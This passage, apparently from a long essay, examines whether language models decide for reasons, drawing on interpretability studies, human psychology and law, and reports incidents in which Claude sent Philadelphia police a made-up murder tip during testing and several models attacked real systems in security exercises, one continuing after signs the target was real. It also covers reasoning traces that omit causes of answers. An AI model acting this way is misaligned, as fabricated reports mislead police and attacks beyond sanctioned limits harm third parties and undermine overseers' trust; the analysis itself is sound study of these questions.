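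### Whether the written reasoning affects the choice

If a model has already settled on an action, the rest of its reasoning might make no difference. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, move one square at a time through a simple maze drawn in text, where it had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They cut off its reasoning at many points and made it choose a direction.

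The preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, which typically happened about halfway through the reasoning. In the 753 cases where the researchers could identify the point at which the text announced the choice, the preferred move had nearly always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens.

The text still had a strong effect. When Okcu and colleagues gave the model one situation together with part of its reasoning from another, the move that matched the borrowed reasoning averaged a probability of about 0.60 to 0.67, and the move that suited the actual situation averaged 0.13 to 0.17. They also inserted a sentence saying that the model's second-favourite move was correct. This changed the preferred move in every case where the eventual move had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5 per cent of cases where that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed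 it in 9.6 per cent of cases overall.

Steering the model by changing its activations produced the intended move in 3.6 per cent of cases, exactly as often as adding a random vector of the same size. The researchers could predict from the same activations how firmly the model preferred its move, but couldn't use them to control the move. They point out that they may just have steered in the wrong place or in the wrong way. The state that controls the move might have been in another layer, or spread over the whole text.

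Reasoning also matters in models that control vehicles. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied models that turn camera images and instructions into actions. When they replaced the model's reasoning with a wrong version and left the image unchanged, its navigation score fell from 72.14 to 11.84 per cent. They then trained models to produce the action before the explanation, and these models performed better. Because the action comes first in these models, even a sensible explanation can't be its cause.

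Removing a model's reasoning can make that reasoning seem more important than it is. In the experiment with conversations, Mendi and Bent found that cutting the reasoning short changed many choices, but replacing the missing part with meaningless filler of the same length changed even more. Much of the disruption came from breaking the usual format. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning brought the model's choices closer than the filler did to those it made with its full reasoning, so the content also had a modest effect.

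A trace can affect an answer and still leave out something important. Cox and colleagues cite an evaluation in which researchers slipped hints into test questions, and the models mentioned using them in less than 20 per cent of samples. Similarly, when the coding agent corrects the leap-year function, its written reasons may help produce the correction without being all of the reasons, or even the main ones. To find out why it left the test alone, a programmer has to read what it wrote and also change the circumstances to see what it does.

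### Whether a model responds to reasons

An early state that causes an action could still be just a reflex. To count as choosing for reasons, the model would have to change its choice when the reasons change. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) examines one kind of reason, the reliability of a source.

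The researchers gave models questions that they could answer correctly, such as who made the Infiniti QX (Nissan), along with a false answer (Fiat). The false answer was either unsourced or attributed to an anonymous Reddit post or an encyclopedia. To measure what they called the competing "beliefs", the researchers took activations from the model's reasoning and inserted them in place of the "x" in the sentence "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model went on to write about Nissan, those activations counted towards Nissan. The score in the table is the share of activations that produced the true answer minus the share that produced the false one, so a negative score means that the false answer came up more often.

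| What the model read before the question | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A neutral mention of the false answer | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false claim, with no source | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| The false claim, from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The false claim, from an encyclopedia | −0.40 | 0.20 |

In both models, the encyclopedia strengthened the false answer more than the Reddit post did, as expected of a system that takes account of reliability. But the source had only a small effect, moving Gemma's score by 0.18, whereas the claim moved it by 0.67 even when it came from Reddit. A person who knows who makes a car would hardly change their mind because of an anonymous post.

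Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues then strengthened the losing answer's representation during the reasoning. They report success in 66.7 to 85.4 per cent of cases, depending on the model, the task and the answer they strengthened. They counted a case as a success if the gap between the two answers' scores moved in the intended direction, even if the model's answer stayed the same, so chance would give 50 per cent. This supports the claim that the representations influence the answer, but doesn't show how often they determine it.

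Whether the models were responding to reasons depends on why the encyclopedia had more effect. They may have learned that true statements tend to follow the word "encyclopedia". That is close to trusting a source, but it could be very shallow. A better test would be to add that the encyclopedia is a hoax edition, or that whoever wrote the Reddit post runs the factory. A system that tracks reliability, rather than reacting to familiar words, should then reverse its preference. The experiment also concerned only beliefs about facts, and choosing for reasons requires goals as well.

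In the maze, the model didn't always act on facts it could report. Okcu and colleagues describe three cases in which gpt-oss-20b correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and still chose that direction. Only 14 of the 682 changes in its preferred move coincided with a change in whether its reports about the maze were correct, so its changes of mind, if that is the right name for them, rarely came from noticing a mistake about where things were.

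### When a leaning counts as a decision

Several of these studies, including the one with the maze, define the moment of decision as the point after which a model, if interrupted, always gives the same answer. This is easy to measure but differs from what people usually mean by deciding. A juror who would say "guilty" if asked halfway through the trial, and who says it again at the end, has not necessarily decided halfway, because she may have been ready to change her mind if the next witness had been convincing. Similarly, the maze model's preferred move stayed the same to the end without interference, but inserting a single sentence could often change it.

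The definition also works backwards from the end, so it will find a decision in almost any process. Suppose a model never settled, and its answer had a constant 5 per cent chance of changing at each of 100 interruptions. The last change would still come about 20 interruptions before the end on average, and a researcher could mistake that change for a decision. Okcu and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation in their experiment. The chance of a change at the next interruption fell from 13.3 per cent in the first tenth of the reasoning to 1.9 per cent in the last, so the preference did become more stable.

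A model's own report of an earlier choice can also be misleading. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) discusses a game in which a language model has supposedly picked a secret number, and the user asks questions before telling it to reveal the number. If someone plays the game 100 times with identical text up to the reveal, the activations up to that point are identical too. If the model then reveals 37 in some games and 73 in others, it can't have picked either number beforehand. The difference arose when the number was randomly drawn at the reveal, although the model writes as if it already had the number in mind. Even if it reveals 37 every time, that doesn't prove it picked 37 earlier, because the final prompt might always lead it to 37.

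These experiments require access to a model's activations, so researchers mostly used open models that are far smaller than the strongest ones in use. Larger models might settle earlier because they need fewer written steps, or later because they consider more alternatives. The models in the experiments chose only whether to call a tool, which of a few options to pick, or which of four directions to move in. None of the experiments followed a coding agent through hours of work in which it could change its plan many times.

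### People also settle early and explain afterwards

Psychologists and neuroscientists have found similar things in people, so the early signals in models don't establish that a model's reasoning is just for show and that only people really deliberate.

In 1983, Benjamin Libet and colleagues asked people to flex a finger or wrist whenever they felt like it, and to note the time on a fast-moving clock when they first felt the urge. A slow change in the brain's electrical activity, the readiness potential, began about 0.55 seconds before the movement, but people reported the urge only about 0.2 seconds before it. Many readers took this to mean that the brain had decided before the person knew. In 2008, Chun Siong Soon and colleagues used brain scans to predict, several seconds before people were aware of choosing, which of two buttons they would press. The predictions were right about 60 per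 cent of the time. Probes can predict a language model's choices much more accurately, but researchers can also record far more from a network than a scanner reveals about a brain.

In 2012, Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed a different explanation of the readiness potential. They suggested that when people have no particular reason to move at one moment rather than another, random fluctuations in brain activity rise and fall, and movement starts when they happen to reach a threshold. Researchers line up the recordings by when each movement began and average the activity before it. This selects the moments when the activity reached the threshold, so the average always shows a rise beforehand, even if nothing had been settled when the rise began. On this view, the decision comes late and the early signal reflects only a tendency to move. Similarly, an early signal in a language model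 may make a tool call more likely without yet being a choice to make one.

The results may not apply to important choices. In 2019, Uri Maoz and colleagues asked people to choose between charities. The usual readiness potential appeared when the choice made no difference to what the charities received, but it was largely absent when the choice determined which charity got the larger donation. Studies of people flexing a finger for no reason may therefore reveal little about how people choose a career, and studies of language models picking a tool from a short list may reveal little about how they plan a research project.

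People's explanations of their choices can also leave out the cause. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers judged four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40 per cent of the shoppers preferred the one on the far right and only 12 per cent the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it had mattered. Language models have a similar weakness. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then picked A more often, but the pattern did not appear in their written explanations.

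The human experiment that most resembles steering is a 2005 study of "choice blindness" by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues. People looked at photographs of two faces and pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter sometimes used a card trick to hand them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. They noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. The rest of the time they explained a choice they hadn't made, and some mentioned details that only the face in their hand had, such as earrings. The steered model that gave reasons for setting the volume to 100 was in a comparable position, because somebody had interfered with it and it had no way to read about that. But unlike the card trick, which changed only what people thought they had done, steering changed what the model did.

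Early commitment and explanations made up afterwards therefore don't distinguish language models from people, but they don't show that the two work in the same way either. Libet compared brain activity with the moment when people said they became aware of an urge. The experiments on models compare activations with written text, and nobody knows whether models have any awareness. The human experiments also mostly used choices where people had no good reason to prefer either option. By contrast, someone who turns down a job because it is too far from her children's school usually knows why, and would take the job if the school moved closer.

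An explanation that comes too late to cause one choice can still affect later ones. In 2014, Johansson and colleagues showed people the same pairs of faces again after the card trick. People who had been told that they chose the face they originally rejected were more likely to pick it this time. A language model's explanation can similarly affect the rest of a conversation.

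## Responsibility and liability for what a network does

People usually demand an explanation for a choice because something has gone wrong. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, filled in a form on a website that collects tips from the public for the Philadelphia police about unsolved murders. The model wrote that it might know something about one of the cases and that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page. It had not seen anyone, and the page did not describe a suspect.

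Anthropic was running an automated test at the time, in which the model had to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating an account, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. The model left the name and contact fields empty and sent the tip, which went to spam. Anthropic found out on 28 September, 72 days after the tip, and told the police on 7 October, according to the timeline in The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

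In the weakest sense, Claude decided to send the tip, because it could have left the form alone. It is harder to tell whether it chose for reasons. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of sensitive forms among four kinds of unintended action. The company thinks Claude was probably producing example content for its task, without trying to mislead anyone. If so, Claude was acting toward a goal, and the empty name field fits this explanation, since Claude had been told not to enter personal data. Better evidence would come from rerunning the test with a pizza order form, or with a warning that detectives read every tip, to see whether Claude's behaviour changed.

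Saying that the model decided to send the tip makes clear that no person picked that page or wrote those words, so anyone who wants to prevent another false tip has to examine how the model behaves as well as what people told it to do. It doesn't follow that the model should be held responsible. Anthropic ran the model on live websites with instructions that didn't cover forms, failed to notice the result for over two months, and then took nine more days to tell the police. The police called the delay "unacceptable" and, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), said that technology companies must stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. These complaints are about the company's conduct, and they would be just as fair if Claude had decided nothing.

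### Causing harm, acting for reasons and deserving blame

A tile that slides off a roof and hits a cyclist causes harm, but it has no reason for doing so. A dog that bites a postman may have a reason, such as keeping strangers out of the yard, but hardly anyone thinks it deserves blame the way a man who punched the postman would. Its owner may train or muzzle it without thinking the dog did anything morally wrong.

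List separates free will from responsibility in a similar way. Judges treat a planned crime differently from harm caused while sleepwalking, and he thinks his three conditions for free will capture that difference. But moral responsibility requires a capacity for moral cognition as well as free will in his sense. In his view, animals arguably lack this capacity even when they have the kind of agency that free will requires.

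An AI agent could be in the same position. Suppose the coding agent needs disk space to run its tests, compares several ways of getting it, and deletes a customer's photographs because that is quickest. It may have represented the options and its goal, and so chosen for reasons, without understanding that the photographs mattered to anybody. An adult could not offer the same excuse, because we expect adults to understand why other people's belongings matter.

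A language model's ability to write a good paragraph on why deleting someone's photographs is wrong is weak evidence that it understands morality. An agent would give stronger evidence if it noticed, without a reminder, that the files belonged to someone, and asked before touching them even when this slowed it down. List thinks that AI systems with free will could plausibly become candidates for moral responsibility, since engineers who want ethical AI may in effect be trying to build moral agents.

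In *Moral Zombies* (2021), the philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that algorithms are neither autonomous nor accountable, however well they imitate someone who is, because they feel nothing. In her view, acting for moral reasons requires valuing things, and only beings with feelings can value anything. She also argues that someone must have felt pain to understand what it means to hurt another. For an algorithm without feelings, "values" would at most be items on a list, each with a number for its importance.

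Véliz's argument is convincing about what it is like to suffer, but moral responsibility may not require that knowledge. Some people are born unable to feel physical pain. If a surgeon with this condition operated without anaesthetic to save time, we would blame her, because she knew that patients suffer and that this was a reason to stop. Véliz could reply that the surgeon has felt grief and fear, so she understands suffering in general. The dispute is then about whether a being that had never felt anything could recognise a reason not to hurt people, or could only process a rule against it. Véliz's argument also wouldn't exclude a machine that had feelings.

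Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argue in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) that something can be a moral agent without having a mind. They count something as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without an outside prompt, and can alter the rules by which it changes. It is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. They distinguish accountability, which applies to the source of the harm, from responsibility, which involves intentions and makes praise or blame appropriate. People can therefore monitor, modify, disconnect or delete a harmful program without considering it guilty.

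In response to the false tip, Anthropic shut down the testing process, added a validation step for future tests, turned off Claude's internet access during internal testing, and said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. But engineers would also repair a faulty brake, so calling a model "accountable" in Floridi and Sanders' sense may mean only that it is the part to fix. They can answer that a brake doesn't adapt to its surroundings, but their notion still leaves out much of what people want from accountability. A surgeon who admits a mistake accepts the criticism and changes what she does because of it, whereas engineers will retrain a model whatever it writes about the incident. Keshet tries to capture that difference by requiring that a responsible agent be able to bear commitments.

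### The responsibility gap

If a machine can do harm for reasons without deserving blame, there may be nobody to blame for the harm. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create this problem. His argument, simplified, has four steps.

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can foresee and control it well enough.
2. Machines that learn sometimes do harm that neither their makers nor their users could foresee or control.
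3. The machines are not responsible either.
4. Therefore, nobody is responsible for some of the harm that these machines do.

With an ordinary machine, the maker is responsible for a badly designed part and the user is responsible for ignoring the manual. It is harder to hold either responsible for what a trained network does, because the engineers don't write the weights themselves and the user cannot read them. Matthias thought that societies would have to give up such machines or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot account for some of what the machines do.

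Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. The aircraft isn't malfunctioning, and it has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong targets. The officer who sent it did not order the attack and could not have predicted it. Punishing the aircraft makes no sense, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that waging war justly requires that someone can fairly be held responsible for such deaths, and concluded that armies should not use these weapons.

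Sparrow's argument depends on the machine being neither too simple nor too sophisticated. If the aircraft were only a complicated bomb, the officer who launched it would be responsible for where it landed. If it were as capable of moral choice as a soldier, the aircraft itself could be to blame. He compares it to a child soldier, whose choices are independent enough to complicate the commander's responsibility but who is not fully responsible for them. The responsibility gap therefore appears only if a system can choose for reasons but cannot be held responsible for its choices. People who think networks only calculate have less reason to believe in the gap than people who think networks decide.

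One reply is that the argument's first step demands too much foresight. A man who releases a tiger in a shopping street doesn't know whom it will attack, but he is responsible for the attack because he knew the risk. The same can hold for a risk that is tiny on each occasion. Suppose one web page in 1,000 has a form that a model shouldn't submit, that the model always submits the forms it finds, and that it visits 5,000 random pages. The chance of at least one bad submission is

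1 − 0.999^5000 = 0.993.

A bad submission somewhere was almost certain, though nobody could have predicted the page or the words. These numbers are invented, but they show why a company has a weak defence if it says it could not have foreseen a false tip about a murder in Philadelphia. It only had to foresee that a model told to perform tasks on random pages might submit something harmful.

This reply doesn't cover people who took every reasonable precaution. Suppose a company tests an agent thoroughly, limits what it can reach and watches it closely, but the agent still does harm in a way that no expert thought possible. It would be unfair to blame anyone at the company. It would also be unfair to blame anyone when a well-maintained tyre bursts and a careful driver hits a pedestrian, yet nobody thinks that tyres create a special moral problem. Sparrow could answer that a burst tyre doesn't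 choose its victims. That difference may explain why people look harder for someone to blame after an attack by a machine, but it doesn't show that someone must be to blame.

Others reply that many people can share the responsibility. Nyholm's view of machines as partners in a human-led collaboration leads to this position, since those who set the goals and could have stepped in remain responsible for what the collaboration does. In the Philadelphia case, one person may have written the instructions, another approved the use of live websites, and a third been assigned to check the records. Each would have done little, and each could honestly say that the tip would not have gone out if the others had done their work better. Large organisations often face this problem, and Floridi's *Faultless Responsibility* (2016) proposes a blunt solution. By default, everyone in a network that causes harm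 is fully responsible for it, whatever they intended, which gives each of them a reason to watch the others. The rule may prevent harm, but it separates responsibility from blame, so it fills the gap only for people who don't insist that someone must deserve punishment.

Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that the gap only seems to exist because we think of responsibility too narrowly. Holding someone responsible can mean judging their character, asking for their reasons, or imposing some consequence on them. If one of these is inappropriate, another may still be appropriate. For example, Anthropic's managers can explain what happened and pay for any damage even if none of them deserves to feel guilty. Tigard is right that this is often all people need. But Matthias and Sparrow were asking who deserves blame, and an explanation from someone who doesn't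 deserve it doesn't answer that question.

The replies therefore make the gap much smaller. Most actual incidents involve some carelessness, and the careless person can be blamed even if a machine chose the final step. The gap remains only in cases where everyone behaved well and the machine did something terrible.

### What talk of machine decisions can hide

Rehak's worry that talk of machine decisions distracts from the people behind the machines would be most serious if the law treated AI systems as persons. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots a special legal status as "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter in 2018, and the Commission never proposed such a status.

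Recognising a machine as the responsible party can be convenient for its owner. Suppose a delivery company could register its robot as a person with €1,000 of its own, and the robot then injured someone whose care cost €1 million. If the robot alone were liable, the victim would get €1,000. This is not a decisive objection to personhood, because a company can already do something similar by setting up a subsidiary with very little money, and compulsory insurance could help in both cases. In a related warning to AI scientists on 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV said that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, according to *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, published by Catholic World News.

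Refusing to talk about machine decisions can also hide what happened. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that several of its models had attacked real systems during security tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* explains that the cause "was not a model deciding to break out". Claude had read that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

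That explains how the models reached real systems, but not everything they did there. In a later assessment, Anthropic edited the record of one run to include stronger signs that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was now more likely but still attacked, so its belief that it was in a simulation cannot fully explain the attack. Anthropic called the models' actions misaligned but narrow in scope, because the models kept trying to solve their exercises and sometimes tried to stop the task.

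Editing the record tested whether a reason against attacking changed what the model did. Someone who dislikes the word "decide" could still report that the output didn't change when the evidence did. But someone satisfied with the explanation "it was a configuration error" may never run the test.

We can take both worries seriously because more than one party can be answerable for the same event. If a delivery driver jumps a red light on his round and hits someone, his employer generally has to pay, even though the driver made the decision. Likewise, accepting that a model chose something need not excuse the company that set it to work.

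### What courts count as a decision

Courts have had to say what a decision is because many legal rights depend on whether someone has made one. The leading Australian case is the Federal Court's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). A taxpayer had asked the tax office to cancel the interest on his debts and agree to a payment arrangement. In December 2014, he received a letter offering to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000 by 30 January 2015, and he paid it. An official had entered some details into a program that generated the letter from a template, but had not checked the finished text. The tax office later told the taxpayer he still owed interest.

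AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains that the two judges in the majority held that a valid decision needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward sign of that conclusion. They accepted that the natural meaning of the letter was that the lump sum would settle the interest as well as the tax. But nobody at the tax office had reached that conclusion, so there was no valid decision and the taxpayer lost. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision has to change with technology because agencies now make decisions with little or no human thought.

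The program only filled in a template, and the power to cancel interest belonged to an official, so the majority asked what had gone on in the official's mind. They did not take a position on whether machines can think. The result is still uncomfortable, because a government department can automate its letters and later escape the consequences of one by showing that no person thought about it.

Australia still has no general answer to who is responsible for what a network does. Some statutes use a legal fiction instead. Under the Migration Act, for example, the minister is treated as having made any decision that an approved computer program produces. The *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal bills, explains that Senate committees will check whether such a provision lets a machine make discretionary or evaluative decisions, and whether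 the system might apply fixed criteria inflexibly to people whose cases deserve individual attention.

The Robodebt scandal, which involved very simple arithmetic, made the need for such checks clear. The government's system spread a person's annual income evenly over the year and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits. Suppose a woman earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year, lost her job and correctly reported no income while claiming benefits in the second half. Spread over 26 fortnights, her earnings come to A$500 a fortnight, so the system would calculate that she had failed to report A$500 for every fortnight on benefits and owed money back.

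According to Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), a royal commission reported in July 2023 that the scheme was unlawful and recommended a legal framework for automated decisions. That framework still did not exist when Chaney introduced a bill to create one on 7 September 2026. The bill would require agencies to tell people when automation had determined an outcome, and would let humans override it. An article on the website of Kate Chaney MP (2026) reports that the government is unlikely to support the bill because it is developing its own safeguards.

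A narrower duty starts on 10 December 2026, as MinterEllison's *OAIC seeks feedback on automated decision-making* (2026) explains. Organisations covered by the Privacy Act will have to disclose in their privacy policies certain uses of computer programs in decisions that could significantly affect people. The duty also covers programs that do something "substantially and directly related" to a decision, so an organisation cannot avoid it by having a person make the final choice. In its *ADM Issues Paper* (2026), the privacy regulator, OAIC, sought views on what that phrase means and what counts as making a decision. One of the paper's fictional test cases is a generative AI system working under human oversight.

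In a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice reached a very different result from the Australian majority. A person identified as OQ could not get a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender a score estimating how likely OQ was to meet payment commitments. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the lender had made the decision.

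The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to grant the loan. Otherwise, OQ would have no effective protection, because SCHUFA would not be making a decision and the lender would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Such a score could come from a formula no more complicated than the one-unit brake's. Article 22 applies to decisions made without human involvement, whereas in *Pintarich* the lack of human thought meant that there was no decision. The test in the SCHUFA case concerned the score's effect on the person it describes, which has little to do with choosing for reasons.

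In February 2025, the same court explained what people can demand when a company uses such a score. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that a complicated formula is not an adequate explanation. The company must describe the procedure it actually applied in a way the customer can understand, which it could do by showing how different personal data would have changed the result. A list of weights does not show which facts made the difference. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 to make it clearer when companies may use fully automated decisions.

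### Who has to pay

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims tribunal in British Columbia considered wrong advice from a chatbot on Air Canada's website. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and the chatbot's advice was that travellers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. According to another page on the website, the reduction did not apply to completed travel, and the airline refused to pay it. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's advice. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission".

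The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the advice. The outcome did not depend on whether the chatbot understood bereavement or meant anything by its answer. The decision does not bind other courts, but it shows how an ordinary legal rule about a company's care can apply to a machine's words. Moffatt fared better than the Australian taxpayer who received the tax office's letter because the tribunal was deciding who should bear a loss, while the Australian court was deciding whether an official had used a power.

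California has put the tribunal's position into law. Since 1 January 2026, AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though they can still raise other defences. If a delivery robot knocks over a pedestrian, its maker may not argue that the robot acted by itself, but may still argue that a cyclist pushed the pedestrian into the robot's path or that nobody could have foreseen the accident.

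AB 316 only partly closes Matthias's gap because it keeps foreseeability as an issue. A victim who has to prove negligence may still lose if the robot did something that no careful maker would have expected. The system's behaviour also still matters, since records of earlier near misses could show that the maker should have expected what the robot did. But the court doesn't need to determine whether the robot decided anything, because the maker could not use such a decision as a defence.

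The EU's new Product Liability Directive goes further, because victims do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Member states must apply it to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider how a product's ability to learn after its release affects that safety. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes.

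A victim must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. If technical complexity makes that excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or link that the evidence makes likely. Manufacturers still have some defences. In most countries, one is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. An AI company might try that defence for behaviour that surprises every expert, but it would be harder to use once researchers had described similar behaviour in other models.

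The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss, so it would not have helped Moffatt or covered the hours that detectives might have wasted on a false tip. The Commission proposed another directive to make it easier to sue over negligence involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025, so such claims depend mostly on national law.

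None of these rules requires a court to settle whether a network can decide, but the question is harder to avoid where a rule depends on what somebody knew. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal dealt with two parties whose trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a fault on a trading platform. The platform reversed the trades and argued that the contracts were void because the party that profited had known of the other's mistake. But nobody on either side was watching when the programs traded.

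The majority held that, because the programs were deterministic, the relevant knowledge was that of the programmer who wrote the profiting side's software. This reasoning suits a program whose author chose each rule, but it suits a language model less well because no programmer worked out what the model would do. That is true even if the model always takes the most probable token, which makes it just as deterministic. A court could ask what information the model had and whether it used it, which would raise much of the dispute about representation. It could also avoid that dispute by asking what a sensible person in the owner's position would have known.

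The same difficulty is greater in criminal law. In Pennsylvania, it is an offence to pretend to give the police information about a crime while knowing that one has none. A person who typed Claude's tip into the form would probably have committed this offence. But nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip when Claude sent it, and a prosecutor cannot charge a model. Matthias's gap therefore exists for this offence, and proving that Claude knew it had seen nobody would not close it. Legislators could close it by making it an offence to run an AI agent on public websites without adequate checks. A jury could then convict the company without evidence of what the agent knew.
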